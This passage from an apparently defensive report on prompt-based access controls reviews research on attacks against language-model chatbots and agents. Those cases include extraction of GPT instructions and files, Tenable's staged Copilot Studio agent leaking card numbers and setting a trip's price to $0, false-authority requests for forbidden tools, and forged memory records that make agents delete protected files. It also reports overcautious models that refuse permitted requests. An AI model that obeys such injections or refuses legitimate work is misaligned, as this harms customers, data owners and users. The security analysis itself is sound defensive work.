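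Ogundoyin and colleagues also credit builders' precautions for some GPTs' resistance. They asked the GPTs that had withstood all seven of their attacks, and those that had withstood none, which model they ran on. GPTs in both groups named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which suggested that the model alone did not explain the difference. However, 11 of the 21 resistant GPTs declined to answer, and models are often wrong about their own version.

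To isolate the effect of the wording, Shen and colleagues combined each of three defensive texts from real GPTs with three sets of ordinary instructions and with none, which made twelve GPTs. They uploaded four test files to each and tried to download them. The table shows the percentage of files that leaked.

| Other instructions | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
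| Set A | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Set B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Set C | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Defence 1 worked perfectly on its own but failed completely when the GPT had any other task. Defence 2 worked only with set A. Defence 3, which forbade downloading and copying files, did best. The exact percentages mean little, since each GPT had only four files and the test used one method of attack. But the pattern should worry anyone who copies a defensive sentence from a forum, because the same sentence may work in one GPT and fail in another, and the builder can't tell which by reading it.

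A precise prohibition can also fail to block requests it doesn't name. Yu and colleagues gave a test GPT a file and told it to refuse requests for the file. Some requests for the GPT's instructions then produced the file's contents, because the model treated the file as part of its instructions. The lecturer could easily make the same mistake by forbidding students to download the answer key but not to ask for a summary of the marking guidance.

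Yu and colleagues also gave four team members experienced in such attacks ten tries each to get past a popular defensive text. With Code Interpreter on, all four extracted the instructions. With it off, three failed and the fourth succeeded on the ninth try. All four got the file whether it was on or off, and one did so on the first try both times. On this evidence, turning off Code Interpreter protected the instructions better than the defensive text did, but four people and one defensive text are too few for a general estimate.

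### What a builder loses

The leaks counted in the audits can be anything from trivial to serious. Some builders mainly fear that others will copy their work. Wei and colleagues reproduced most of a GPT's behaviour from its instructions alone, which shows that copying can take little effort. They also looked for copying among published GPTs and found 12 pairs from different builders with nearly identical instructions, 10 of which had since disappeared from the store. This doesn't prove that anyone extracted the text, because both builders might have used the same public template. Chatbot instructions circulate widely in any case. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), for example, drew on a community collection with 1,107 prompts for purpose-built chatbots.

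Exposed files can do more damage, and to more people. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 PDF files they had downloaded from GPTs and judged that 163 (28.8%) infringed copyright. They counted only files with an explicit copyright notice, so the true share may be higher. The files included textbooks from major publishers, internal documents of a listed company and training materials for professional exams that cost over $2,000. The builders of these chatbots had often put other people's property at risk. Leaking the lecturer's answer key would harm nobody outside the course, but it could force the lecturer to write new problem sets.

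A passcode in the instructions normally leaks with them, as it did in Tensor Trust. None of the three audits counted passcodes, so the 98.8% is not the share of GPTs that exposed one. Wei and colleagues found that some GPTs left out their defensive sentences while disclosing the rest. An extraction might therefore miss a passcode rule, though an attacker who notices the gap can ask again.

Many instructions contain no secrets, and their builders may lose little if they leak. In *Revealing original instructions of a GPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported a way to extract them, and another replied that the instructions were not private and that this was not a bug. That is a user's opinion, not OpenAI's policy, but some AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, publish system prompts for their own chatbots. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared leaked system prompts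 with published ones and found that the leaked text consisted mostly of operating details. If the lecturer's instructions said only to be patient and to give hints before solutions, a student could read them without harming the course.

This argument is sound for such instructions, but it is weaker for a builder who sells a GPT whose value lies in the wording of its instructions, and it fails for the lecturer, who put the staff code in them. Operating details can also help an attacker if they include the conditions under which the chatbot will do something. Ogundoyin and colleagues warn that leaked instructions could help attackers work out a GPT's restrictions and get around them. They did not measure how much this helps, and Tensor Trust players got past many rules without seeing them first.

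How much an attacker gains from reading a rule probably depends on what the rule requires. If the rule has the chatbot give the answer key to anyone who claims to be a teaching assistant, a student who reads it learns what to claim. Reading the rule helps less when it requires a code that ordinary software checks and that isn't in the instructions, because the student still doesn't have the code.

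## Rules about identity, roles and permitted actions

A rule about identity gives the model much less to check than a passcode rule, where the student's message either contains the staff code or doesn't. Suppose the lecturer connects the course assistant to the marks database so that students can look up their own marks, and tells it to confirm their identity first. A student types a name and a student number. If the model has the class list, it can check that they match, but it can't tell who typed them, and many classmates know both.

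If the connection uses the lecturer's own credentials, the database won't block a request for records that the user isn't allowed to see, because every request comes from the lecturer's account and is valid. Software limits the chatbot to the records that the connection can reach, but only a sentence in the instructions is supposed to limit it to those the user is allowed to see. On a course with 300 students, the connection can reach all 300 records but each student may see only one, so the privacy of the other 299 students' marks depends on how the model interprets a message.

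A connection that can change records adds another risk. Microsoft (2026) points out that an injection against a summarising chatbot can bias the summary, whereas one against an agent "can trigger an action". An agent here is a chatbot that chooses and runs tools, which are operations such as fetching a record or sending an email. A student who talks the course assistant into raising a mark doesn't need to extract anything first, and the new mark stays in the database after the conversation ends.

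### Tenable's travel agent

The security company Tenable demonstrated both kinds of failure in December 2025. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that its researchers built in Copilot Studio. They filled a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and lists, with invented customers and card numbers. Without human approval, the agent could create reservations, retrieve them to send customers a summary, and edit them to change the dates or number of guests. It also had a price list for extras such as a spa day. *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks* (Watson, 2025) reports that the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

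The researchers first asked the agent which actions it could perform, and it refused to say. When they rephrased the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, it listed every action with a description.

Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the customers' card details for all three. Tenable had given the agent an action called "get item" rather than "get items", expecting this to limit a customer to viewing one reservation at a time. The agent ran "get item" three times and put the results in one message.

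The free trip came from an injection that made the agent use its update action to change the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed that action to change dates and guest numbers, but the same permission also covered the price field.

According to Tenable, the card data leaked in response to a plain request, although press reports such as Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* attribute the leak to prompt injection. A filter that looks for attacks would therefore find nothing suspicious in a question about three reservations.

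Limiting the agent to one reservation at a time would not have protected customers' records even if the limit had held, because a customer could have asked for reservation 23, then 24, then 25. The limit restricted how many records the agent fetched in one call, but the agent needed to check whether the reservation belonged to the person asking. In practice, it seems to have accepted the reservation number alone as proof of identity, and anyone can guess the next number in a sequence.

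The $0 trip would have been possible even with perfect authentication, because a correctly identified customer could still ask the agent to change the price of their own booking. The missing part was authorization, a limit on which fields a customer may change. Tenable's five closing recommendations cover permissions, the separation of sensitive data, and monitoring, but don't include better wording of the instructions.

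### How much one staged case can show

Tenable's researchers built the agent, invented the data and carried out the attack themselves. Their post doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory about a different product, says that an injection did not work every time, and the same may be true of the travel agent. Tenable also sells software for securing AI systems, which the post promotes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports, because too many exist to advertise the company behind them.

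A single counterexample is enough to show that an instruction to verify identity guarantees nothing. It doesn't establish how often a real customer would succeed, or how many Copilot Studio agents have similar permissions. But the connection could reach every reservation and overwrite every price on each attempt, whether or not the agent refused. A model that refused nineteen such requests in twenty would still let one customer travel for free.

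Neither Tenable's post nor the reports by Watson, Ynetnews and Petri (*Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*) include a response from Microsoft. Petri attributes the weakness to the way the agent interprets language and to its broad permissions, rather than to the platform's code. If that is right, Microsoft may have had nothing to patch, since the organisation that builds the agent sets its permissions.

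Microsoft did respond to another Copilot Studio case in 2025. The security company Zenity made a replica of a well-known agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey and emailed it an injection. The agent replied with customer data. According to Zenity's account, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft rated the problem critical and issued a fix within two months. In Zenity's tests, the fix appeared to consist mainly of a classifier, a program that recognises injections and blocks them before they reach the agent. Zenity doubted that this made agents safe. The classifier stopped the texts Zenity had used, but it would presumably have let through a polite request for reservations 23 to 25.

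### False authority and forbidden tools

Tenable got the list of actions by making a request look as if it came from the builder. Attackers can also claim to be an administrator or a senior manager. If such a claim works, whether the rule or the model is at fault depends on how the builder wrote the rule. If anyone who claims to be a teaching assistant can have the answer key under the rule, a model that gives it to a lying student has followed a bad rule correctly. If the rule forbids an action no matter who asks, the claim should make no difference, and the model is at fault if it does.

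In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested a rule that forbids actions no matter who asks for them. He assembled 507 tools modelled on real services and sorted them into areas such as payments, analytics and messaging. Each test gave an agent a job in one area and a task that called for a tool from another. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer demands an urgent refund from an analytics agent. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, 50 for each of four types of attack, and showed the model between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

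Each model did the tasks first with no guidance and then with instructions that listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In a third condition, software removed the forbidden tools before the model saw them, so it could not choose one. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool under the first two conditions, in that order.

| Type of request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
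|---|---|---|---|
| Names the forbidden operation | 52 → 34 | 62 → 6 | 58 → 12 |
| Implies it without naming it | 52 → 58 | 82 → 6 | 82 → 12 |
| Claims authority to override the limits | 56 → 34 | 84 → 4 | 96 → 22 |
| Adds it to a permitted first step | 34 → 22 | 36 → 0 | 38 → 0 |
| All 200 tasks | 48.5 → 37.0 | 66.0 → 4.0 | 68.5 → 11.5 |

The figures relevant to access rules come from the tests with the list, where models chose forbidden tools in 4.0% to 37.0% of cases overall and 4% to 34% of cases involving false authority. The paper's abstract reports that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases even when explicitly instructed not to, and gives a 96% rate for false authority. Both of those figures come from the tests without guidance, where the models had no instruction to break, so they show how strongly the tasks encouraged models to choose the forbidden tool.

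With the list in place, false authority was the most effective attack only against Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave way in 11 of 50 tasks, compared with 6 for direct requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave way to false authority in only two tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B did worst on requests that implied the forbidden operation, and chose the wrong tool in three more of those tasks with the list than without it. The list clearly helped overall, but by very different amounts across models. The 95% intervals are 1.8–7.7% for Llama and 30.5–43.9% for Qwen, although the two models are similar in size.

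Uppala's test design could have inflated these rates. In ordinary use, a chatbot can refuse a request, but he forced the models to call a tool on every task, so they could not refuse, ask a question or explain that the request was outside their job. A model could obey its rules only by picking a permitted tool that could not do what the user asked.

Uppala also tested the models with the option of calling no tool, but on ordinary requests rather than the 200 attacks. On 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, Haiku with the list called no tool 99% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% failure rate might therefore be much lower if it were free to refuse, but this test doesn't show whether it would also turn away the supposed finance officer.

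The same test included 140 legitimate requests. Haiku made exactly the right call on only 19.3% of them, compared with 60.7% for Qwen and 77.9% for Llama. It did slightly worse without the list, so the list wasn't the cause. Uppala notes that a reply without a tool call may be a request for clarification, so its failures aren't all false refusals. Still, an agent that so seldom does what it is allowed to do would be nearly as useless to a customer as one that refuses.

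The choice of models limits the result too. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small models from 2024, and Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line, although Uppala calls it a frontier model. Larger current models may do better. Uppala also used a single template for the instructions, and concedes that worked examples or repeated revision might lower the rates. Custom GPTs and similar chatbots usually have a handful of tools rather than a hundred, which probably makes a list easier to follow.

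A list of permitted tools would not have protected Tenable's travel agent. The agent was permitted to fetch and update reservations, and its job required both. The harm came from which reservation it fetched and which field it updated. To cover this in the instructions, a builder would need to describe the allowed uses of each tool, and the model would have to work out from the conversation whether each use was allowed.

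### When the model knows the user's role

A model that can't verify identity might still apply a rule properly if trustworthy software told it who was asking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this without attacks or false claims. The model received a question about a database, along with the user's identity and permissions, and had to either write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or refuse.

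The researchers added permissions to two existing collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, to make about 19,600 and 35,800 test queries. Each database had four roles. One could see everything, one only some tables, one all the tables but only some columns, and the most restricted could see very little. An ordinary program worked out the right decision for each query, and the researchers marked the models against those decisions.

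They scored refusals by precision, the share of a model's refusals that were correct, and recall, the share of forbidden questions that it refused. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On these definitions, 1 minus recall is the rate of wrong disclosure, and 1 minus precision is the share of refusals that turned away a legitimate user. GPT-4o-mini, deciding in a single step on Spider, let through 29.2% of forbidden questions, and 8.8% of its refusals were wrong. When a second copy of the model checked each query against the permissions, wrong disclosures fell to 13.8%, wrong refusals rose to 10.7% of all refusals, and the F1 score rose from 0.797 to 0.877. The other three models also improved.

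Longer policies made every design less reliable. The two-step system's F1 score on BIRD fell from 0.90 with short policies, which averaged 2,700 characters, to 0.69 with long ones, which averaged 22,700. The lecturer's rule is one sentence, but an organisation that wrote out the permissions of every department would soon need a long policy.

Klisura and colleagues also report a leakage rate for each policy length, ranging from 5.5% to 40%, which they define as the share of queries that the model permitted when it should have refused. Some of these figures can't be right as labelled. With long policies, the two-step system reportedly refused 97.4% of forbidden queries, so at most 2.6% could leak, yet its leakage rate is 33.0%. The numbers for the systems without extra training are consistent if "leakage" means wrong refusals as a share of all queries, or if precision and recall describe permissions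 rather than refusals. Either way, the two-step system made one kind of error on a third of all queries with long policies, but the table doesn't show whether it wrongly permitted or wrongly refused them. The same doubt applies to the Spider percentages above.

A smaller test suggests that wrong refusals can be a severe problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of roles and permissions in an organisation, which resemble a builder's instructions more than database permissions do. It had to decide whether to grant each request in full, in part or not at all. When it decided in one step, it scored an F1 of zero for full grants on both the medium and the hard questions, so it practically never granted full access correctly. Adding a checking step raised the scores only to 0.09 and 0.075.

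Smaller models sometimes began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. A builder testing a rule in the preview pane might read only those first two words and miss the failure.

### Training a model to respect roles

Another way to improve on written instructions is to train the model on examples of who may see what. Klisura and colleagues tried this with two small models. The better one, Mistral-7B, reached an F1 score of 0.933 on new questions from Spider, a higher score than any of their untrained systems achieved. On BIRD, which it had not seen in training, it scored 0.663.

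Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) studied training in more depth in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each, one with a chief executive directly above everyone else and the other with departments and managers. For each organisation, they made one dataset by sorting existing questions into roles and used a language model to generate another. They then trained models on 6,000 examples per dataset and tested them on 1,000 more. Software added the user's role to the start of every request, and the user could not change the role.

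Some of the trained models output only a decision to grant or deny access, while others wrote the answer or refusal. The table shows both approaches for Llama 3.2 3B. Wrong disclosure is the percentage of forbidden requests that the model granted, and wrong refusal is the percentage of permitted requests that it refused.

| Task and data | Wrong disclosure | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decides only, sorted questions | 20.0 | 6.0 |
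| Decides only, generated questions | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| Writes the reply, sorted questions | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Writes the reply, generated questions | 30.0 | 5.5 |

The best models in the study reached an accuracy of about 90%, but even the most accurate one wrongly granted 18.9% of forbidden requests. The errors also varied widely between training runs or organisations. For Llama 3.2 3B deciding on generated questions, the standard deviation of the wrong disclosure rate was 24.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

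The model failed mostly on requests from insiders. When it only had to decide whether to allow a request, it rejected every one from a role that did not exist in the organisation. When a real role asked for something above its level or outside its department, it rejected only 80.0% of requests on the sorted questions and 72.3% on the generated ones. Students and teaching assistants are both real roles on the lecturer's course, so the harder case is the relevant one there.

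Almheiri and colleagues also tested false authority by prefixing forbidden requests with a claim of seniority, an invented role or an order to ignore the policy. Llama 3.2 3B resisted 70% of these after ordinary role training and 87% when the training had included such claims. Without the false claims, the model had already granted 20.0% and 27.7% of forbidden requests on the two kinds of data, so the claims may account for only part of the failures. The model's input also contained the user's true role, which contradicted the false one. A custom GPT used as a course assistant lacks this information, so nothing in its input contradicts a student who claims to be a teaching assistant.

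A builder who only fills in a custom GPT's settings can't use either method. The settings have no field for a second model that inspects each query before it runs, or for training examples that change the model itself. Both studies also assumed that trustworthy software inserts each user's role, which the builder can't set up. An organisation with programmers could build these things, but it could instead have the database check the user's permissions directly.

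Some of the findings carry over to written instructions. In Klisura and colleagues' tests on Spider, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.832 when the prompt gave examples and told it to work out what a question needed and compare that with the permissions before deciding. Without the reasoning step, it scored 0.743. The lecturer could add a similar instruction in a sentence, although newer models that reason by default may gain less from it. Adding examples is riskier, because they raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.797 to 0.832 but lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.832 to 0.717.

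Roles are easier to add through written instructions than through training. Almheiri and colleagues did not address how to add or change roles after training, so their method would require training the model again for each new role. If the course took on an external examiner, the lecturer could add the role to the instructions in a minute, but would then rely on the model to recognise the examiner from what they typed.

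## How far model training makes instructions hold

Role training prepares a model for one organisation's rules. The companies that develop large models instead teach the instruction hierarchy, which is meant to make a model respect any builder's rules. The model that the platform supplies already has this training, so builders get it without asking.

### Training examples with conflicts in them

The method comes from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models often gave a builder's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. The paper compared this to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It ranked the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and last the text returned by tools, such as web pages.

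A model that ignored every instruction ranked below the system prompt would be useless, so training has to teach it which requests to follow. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the builder's purpose and misaligned if it opposes that purpose or has nothing to do with it. For a chatbot that sells cars, a request to answer in Spanish is aligned, while an attempt to give it a different job is misaligned.

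To create aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They spread the parts over the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to reply as if the builder had written the whole request.

For misaligned examples, a language model wrote a system prompt with a rule in it, such as never to give legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick a chatbot into breaking the rule. Here the researchers trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the offending instruction. If u is the legitimate part of the input, a is the misaligned instruction and f₀ is the model that supplies the target replies, the aim is

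f(p ⊕ u ⊕ a) ≈ f₀(p ⊕ u)

The training target is a refusal when nothing sensible remains to answer. The model also learned to refuse requests for its system prompt but to answer harmless questions about the prompt, such as whether the model can browse the web.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, first to imitate the target replies and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. They compared it with a copy that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. The model trained on the hierarchy resisted attacks better on all the main tests, with a 63% improvement against extraction of the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including attempts to extract a password. Simply describing the ranking in the system prompt helped far less.

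The trained model refused more of the harmless questions about its instructions and more of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect on ordinary use. They used attacks from Tensor Trust but measured only how often the model resisted them, not whether it still accepted correct codes, so their results don't show how many teaching assistants it would lock out.

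The ranking also depends on the labels the platform gives each message to mark it as coming from the builder, the user or a tool. The model learns to give more weight to text with a privileged label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this makes correct labelling a security requirement, because attackers can forge labels inside a tool's output to make that output look more privileged than it is.

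### Where the builder stands in OpenAI's ranking

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first edition already said that the developer's message should take precedence over the user's when they conflict, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, noted. By October 2025 the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had six levels:

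1. Root rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user.
3. Developer instructions come from those who build on OpenAI's models, including the builders of custom GPTs.
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the context alone can override.
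6. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

"System" here refers to OpenAI's own rules, so a builder's system prompt belongs on the third level. The lecturer's rule therefore outranks whatever a student types, and an instruction hidden in an essay has no authority. But students and teaching assistants are both on the fourth level, so the ranking doesn't determine which of them may see the answer key. The model has to apply the lecturer's rule, and it must still judge whether a message satisfies that rule.

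OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow it. Published training methods also cover fewer levels than the Model Spec lists. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels and states that no earlier published method went beyond three or four. OpenAI may train its models on more levels than its published methods cover.

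### Training on instructions from real GPTs

Wallace and colleagues published little about their data. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built an open dataset for training models to follow chatbot builders' instructions, using instructions that people had written for actual chatbots. Many came from public collections of prompts extracted from GPT Store chatbots, and others came from HuggingChat, a free chatbot service.

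One of these prompts contains a passcode rule. Its chatbot plays a duck in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only with quacks and gestures, but a user can unlock its secret backstory by typing an exact phrase. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the rules in each prompt, then write about five user messages that fitted the rules and five that conflicted with at least one. The conflicting messages for the duck included a threat to stop feeding it. The 1,850 prompts yielded 18,497 messages.

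In the first stage of training, models imitated GPT-4o's replies to these messages, along with other conversations. The second stage used pairs of replies to the same message. In the pairs made from this dataset, the better reply came from GPT-4o and the worse one from Mistral 7B, a small model that broke the builder's rules more often. The method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to increase

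log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to a reply and π₀ is the probability before this stage. The model is therefore rewarded for making the rule-following reply more likely relative to the rule-breaking one, compared with where it started.

Mu and colleagues tested the results on several benchmarks, including a version of Tensor Trust with the defence in the system prompt and no closing instruction. In the table, which gives percentages, "imitation" is the first stage and "preference" is the second.

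| Model | Overrides resisted | Extraction resisted | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 91.4 | 81.6 |
| o3-mini | 79.4 | 95.2 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as released | 50.3 | 42.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, imitation | 52.7 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, imitation and preference | 76.4 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | 35.8 | 71.4 | 84.5 |
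| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation and preference | 75.8 | 40.0 | 49.0 |

Imitation training nearly doubled Llama's resistance to extraction and made it accept far more correct codes, but did little against overrides. Preference training then corrected much of the weakness against overrides but reversed some of the other gains. Even so, the finished model averaged 78.5% across the three measures, compared with 71.8% for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its own hierarchy methods. The finished model still failed against almost a quarter of the overrides and rejected 15% of the correct codes.

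The preference stage more than doubled Qwen's resistance to overrides, but the model then rejected half the correct codes and failed against 60% of the extraction attacks. A teaching assistant with the right code could therefore be refused, while a student could often extract it.

Models also broke rules when nobody attacked them. Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases that used no special attack techniques. Some fitted the builder's rules, while others plainly conflicted with them. GPT-4o followed the rules in 65.3% of these cases, and o3-mini, which was trained to reason before it answers, followed them in 83.3%. Reasoning seemed to help models find the relevant rule in a long conversation. It helped less where the user's text contradicted the rule, and o3-mini did about as well as GPT-4o on Tensor Trust.

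In another test, the researchers put between one and twenty simple if-then rules into the instructions of a text adventure game and triggered each rule in turn. As the number of rules grew, the share of conversations in which a model followed all of them fell towards zero. This is a strict standard, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all twenty in only 36% of conversations (0.95²⁰). But the prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 rules on average, and each warning a builder adds to protect a code is another rule the model may fail to follow.

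Some methods try to help the model distinguish who wrote what. Mu and colleagues attached a marker to every token showing whether it came from the builder, the user or a tool. On Tensor Trust, this changed the average scores of four small models by between −1.8 and +2.3 percentage points. These changes are small for a method that directly targets the problem of the model reading everything as one text.

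Another method computes each token's probability twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log P′ = log P(without) + γ [log P(with) − log P(without)]

The model behaves as usual when γ = 1, and a higher γ gives the builder's instructions more influence. Raising it increased the released Llama's average on Tensor Trust from 55.5% to 61.0%, but increased the trained version's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%. People who build no-code chatbots have no field for setting γ.

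### How far the rates move

The models in that table date from 2024 and early 2025. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) provides many measurements of newer models and good reasons to distrust any single one of those measurements. Leong tested agents that could delete files. In most of the experiments, a forged record in the agent's memory claimed the authority to order a deletion, while another record told the agent to preserve the files. The forged record resembles an indirect injection more than a student's message to the course assistant, but the model faces a similar choice between a rule and a text that claims to override it.

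The work calls for some caution because Leong is an independent researcher working alone, has released no data, and in an October 2026 revision withdrew the August version's interpretation of its main results. The August version reported that GPT-4.1 mini recognised forged authority in nearly all trials and deleted the files anyway. But the program that counted recognitions searched for words such as "fabricated", and mostly found them in sentences denying that anything was fabricated. When Leong repeated the experiment, the model deleted the files just as often, but two other models acting as judges found at most one reply in 150 that treated the claim of authority as false.

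The method of counting breaches mattered just as much. Leong ran 50 wordings of the attack against 29 models, producing 14,294 valid trials on a simulated file system. Under the rule fixed in advance, a trial counted only if the agent named the protected folder when it called the delete tool, and the average breach rate was 1.21%. Many agents instead asked to delete the folder above it, which on a real computer would delete the protected one too. Counting those trials raises the average to 12.9%, and counting every request to delete anything raises it to 20.2%. Leong chose the second rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but it is closer to what the files' owner would care about.

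Rewording the attack could greatly change how often a model obeyed it. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything when the forged record used conspicuous signs of authority and urgency. It made deletions in 80.7% of trials with a polite notice, and in 84.0% with a plain request that claimed no authority. The model apparently refused because of the alarming wording, not because it had worked out who was entitled to give the order, so a test that used only that wording would have missed the weakness.

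The builder's wording also matters. With one fixed attack, o4-mini made the deletion call in 96% of trials when its system prompt did not forbid deletion, and in 40.5% when the prompt allowed only reading and prohibited deletion. The user's request also differed between the two prompts, so the prohibition may not account for the whole difference. With ten new attacks, the rate was zero under both prompts. The explicit rule helped against the first attack, but the failure rate measured with it depended on which attacks the tester chose.

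The test closest to a builder's access rule ran 50 new attacks ten times each on 15 models, using the stricter prompt. Models made a forbidden deletion call in 132 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 120 of these, failing in 24.0% of its trials. Twelve models had no failures, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Zero in 500 trials is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the ten repetitions of each attack add no new information, the result amounts to zero in 50, which is compatible with a true success rate of almost 6% for attacks of that kind. A model can also score zero by failing to act on any request. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of the forbidden deletions, but under one arrangement of the messages it also carried out none of the 50 deletions that the user was allowed to request. Its apparent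 resistance may therefore have been a failure to do the job, as with Llama 2 7B's rejection of valid codes in the original Tensor Trust tests.

The same model can behave differently depending on which version of the provider's servers it runs on. Under otherwise identical conditions, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 16 of 74 trials on one version of OpenAI's servers and in 1 of 126 on another. A builder cannot choose between these versions and normally wouldn't know they exist.

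### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures an average. If s(aᵢ) is the success rate of attack i, a test with m attacks reports

(1/m) Σ s(aᵢ)

but an attacker who can try several and keep the best one gets something closer to the maximum of s(a), over every attack they can think of, including those that are not in the test. For GPT-4.1 mini in Leong's test with the stricter prompt, the average was 24.0%. Behind that average, 29 of the 50 attacks never worked, while the best worked every time. A student who found the best one would have no use for the average.

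Developers can train a model against known kinds of attack, which will raise its scores on those attacks whether or not it has become harder to fool in new ways. Wallace and colleagues guarded against this by leaving some kinds of attack out of the training, but those attacks were also fixed in advance, so they did not change in response to the trained model's replies. Tensor Trust players did adapt their attacks to the replies they got, and a student using the course assistant would too.

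Leong ran a small adaptive test in which a language model, without access to the text of the defence, wrote attacks and revised them based on which ones succeeded. The target was GPT-4.1 mini with the strongest single piece of defensive wording that Leong had found for it. Within 50 tries, the attacking model produced a version that worked every time. In a second run, a different attacking model took 62 tries to produce a version that worked in three trials out of five, and that version then succeeded on all 120 new tasks.

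Claude Sonnet 5 withstood 900 attack attempts over 20 rounds, so training can evidently make a large difference. But GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the attacks in that test, and a more capable attacker might have done better. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model in the same line, resisted three of four reworded attacks but failed against the fourth in 69.3% of trials. The attack that had succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini stopped working in later months, for reasons Leong could not identify. An adaptive test is harder to pass than a fixed one, but its result still covers only one attacker and one version of a model.

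### Rare breaches and guarantees

Training is still reliable enough for many purposes. The better recent models resist most of what ordinary users would try, and most users of a course assistant won't try to get around its rules. Suppose students make 2,000 attempts in a year to get around a rule that the assistant must give hints before solutions, and 0.5% succeed. Students would then see a solution too early ten times a year, which isn't harmful enough to justify hiring a programmer to prevent it.

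The calculation depends on each breach doing a small, separate amount of harm. A low average is therefore little reassurance for the staff code, where the first breach can give the whole class access, or for a connection that can change marks.

The opposing view is that an instruction is not an access control, however rarely it fails. Both sides appeal to the history of SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in text typed by a visitor. If that text contains a command, the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command first, with a gap in it, and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so the visitor's text can't change the command.

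Software developers solved attacks such as SQL injection by no longer treating user input as privileged instructions, and Wallace and colleagues propose to teach language models the same distinction. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It said that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy of that kind.

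The sceptics have the better argument on this point. A database is built to keep commands separate from a user's text, whatever the user writes, whereas a trained model has only learned a tendency to separate them, which the user's text can still weaken. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes work. Leong concludes that limits which must hold whatever the model does have to be enforced outside it.

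Training is still useful because it determines how often a bad instruction from a user gets through, which is all that matters for the hints rule. But to rely on a rule protecting the answer key, the lecturer would have to know that no student will find an attack that works, and neither a benchmark nor an afternoon of testing in the preview pane can establish that.

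## Access controls enforced outside the model

A program that hands over the answer key only after checking a code applies a general principle: data that a user may not see should never reach the model. Let A(u) be the material that user u may see. Software selects it on the basis of the sign-in, and the model computes

r = f(p ⊕ A(u) ⊕ q)

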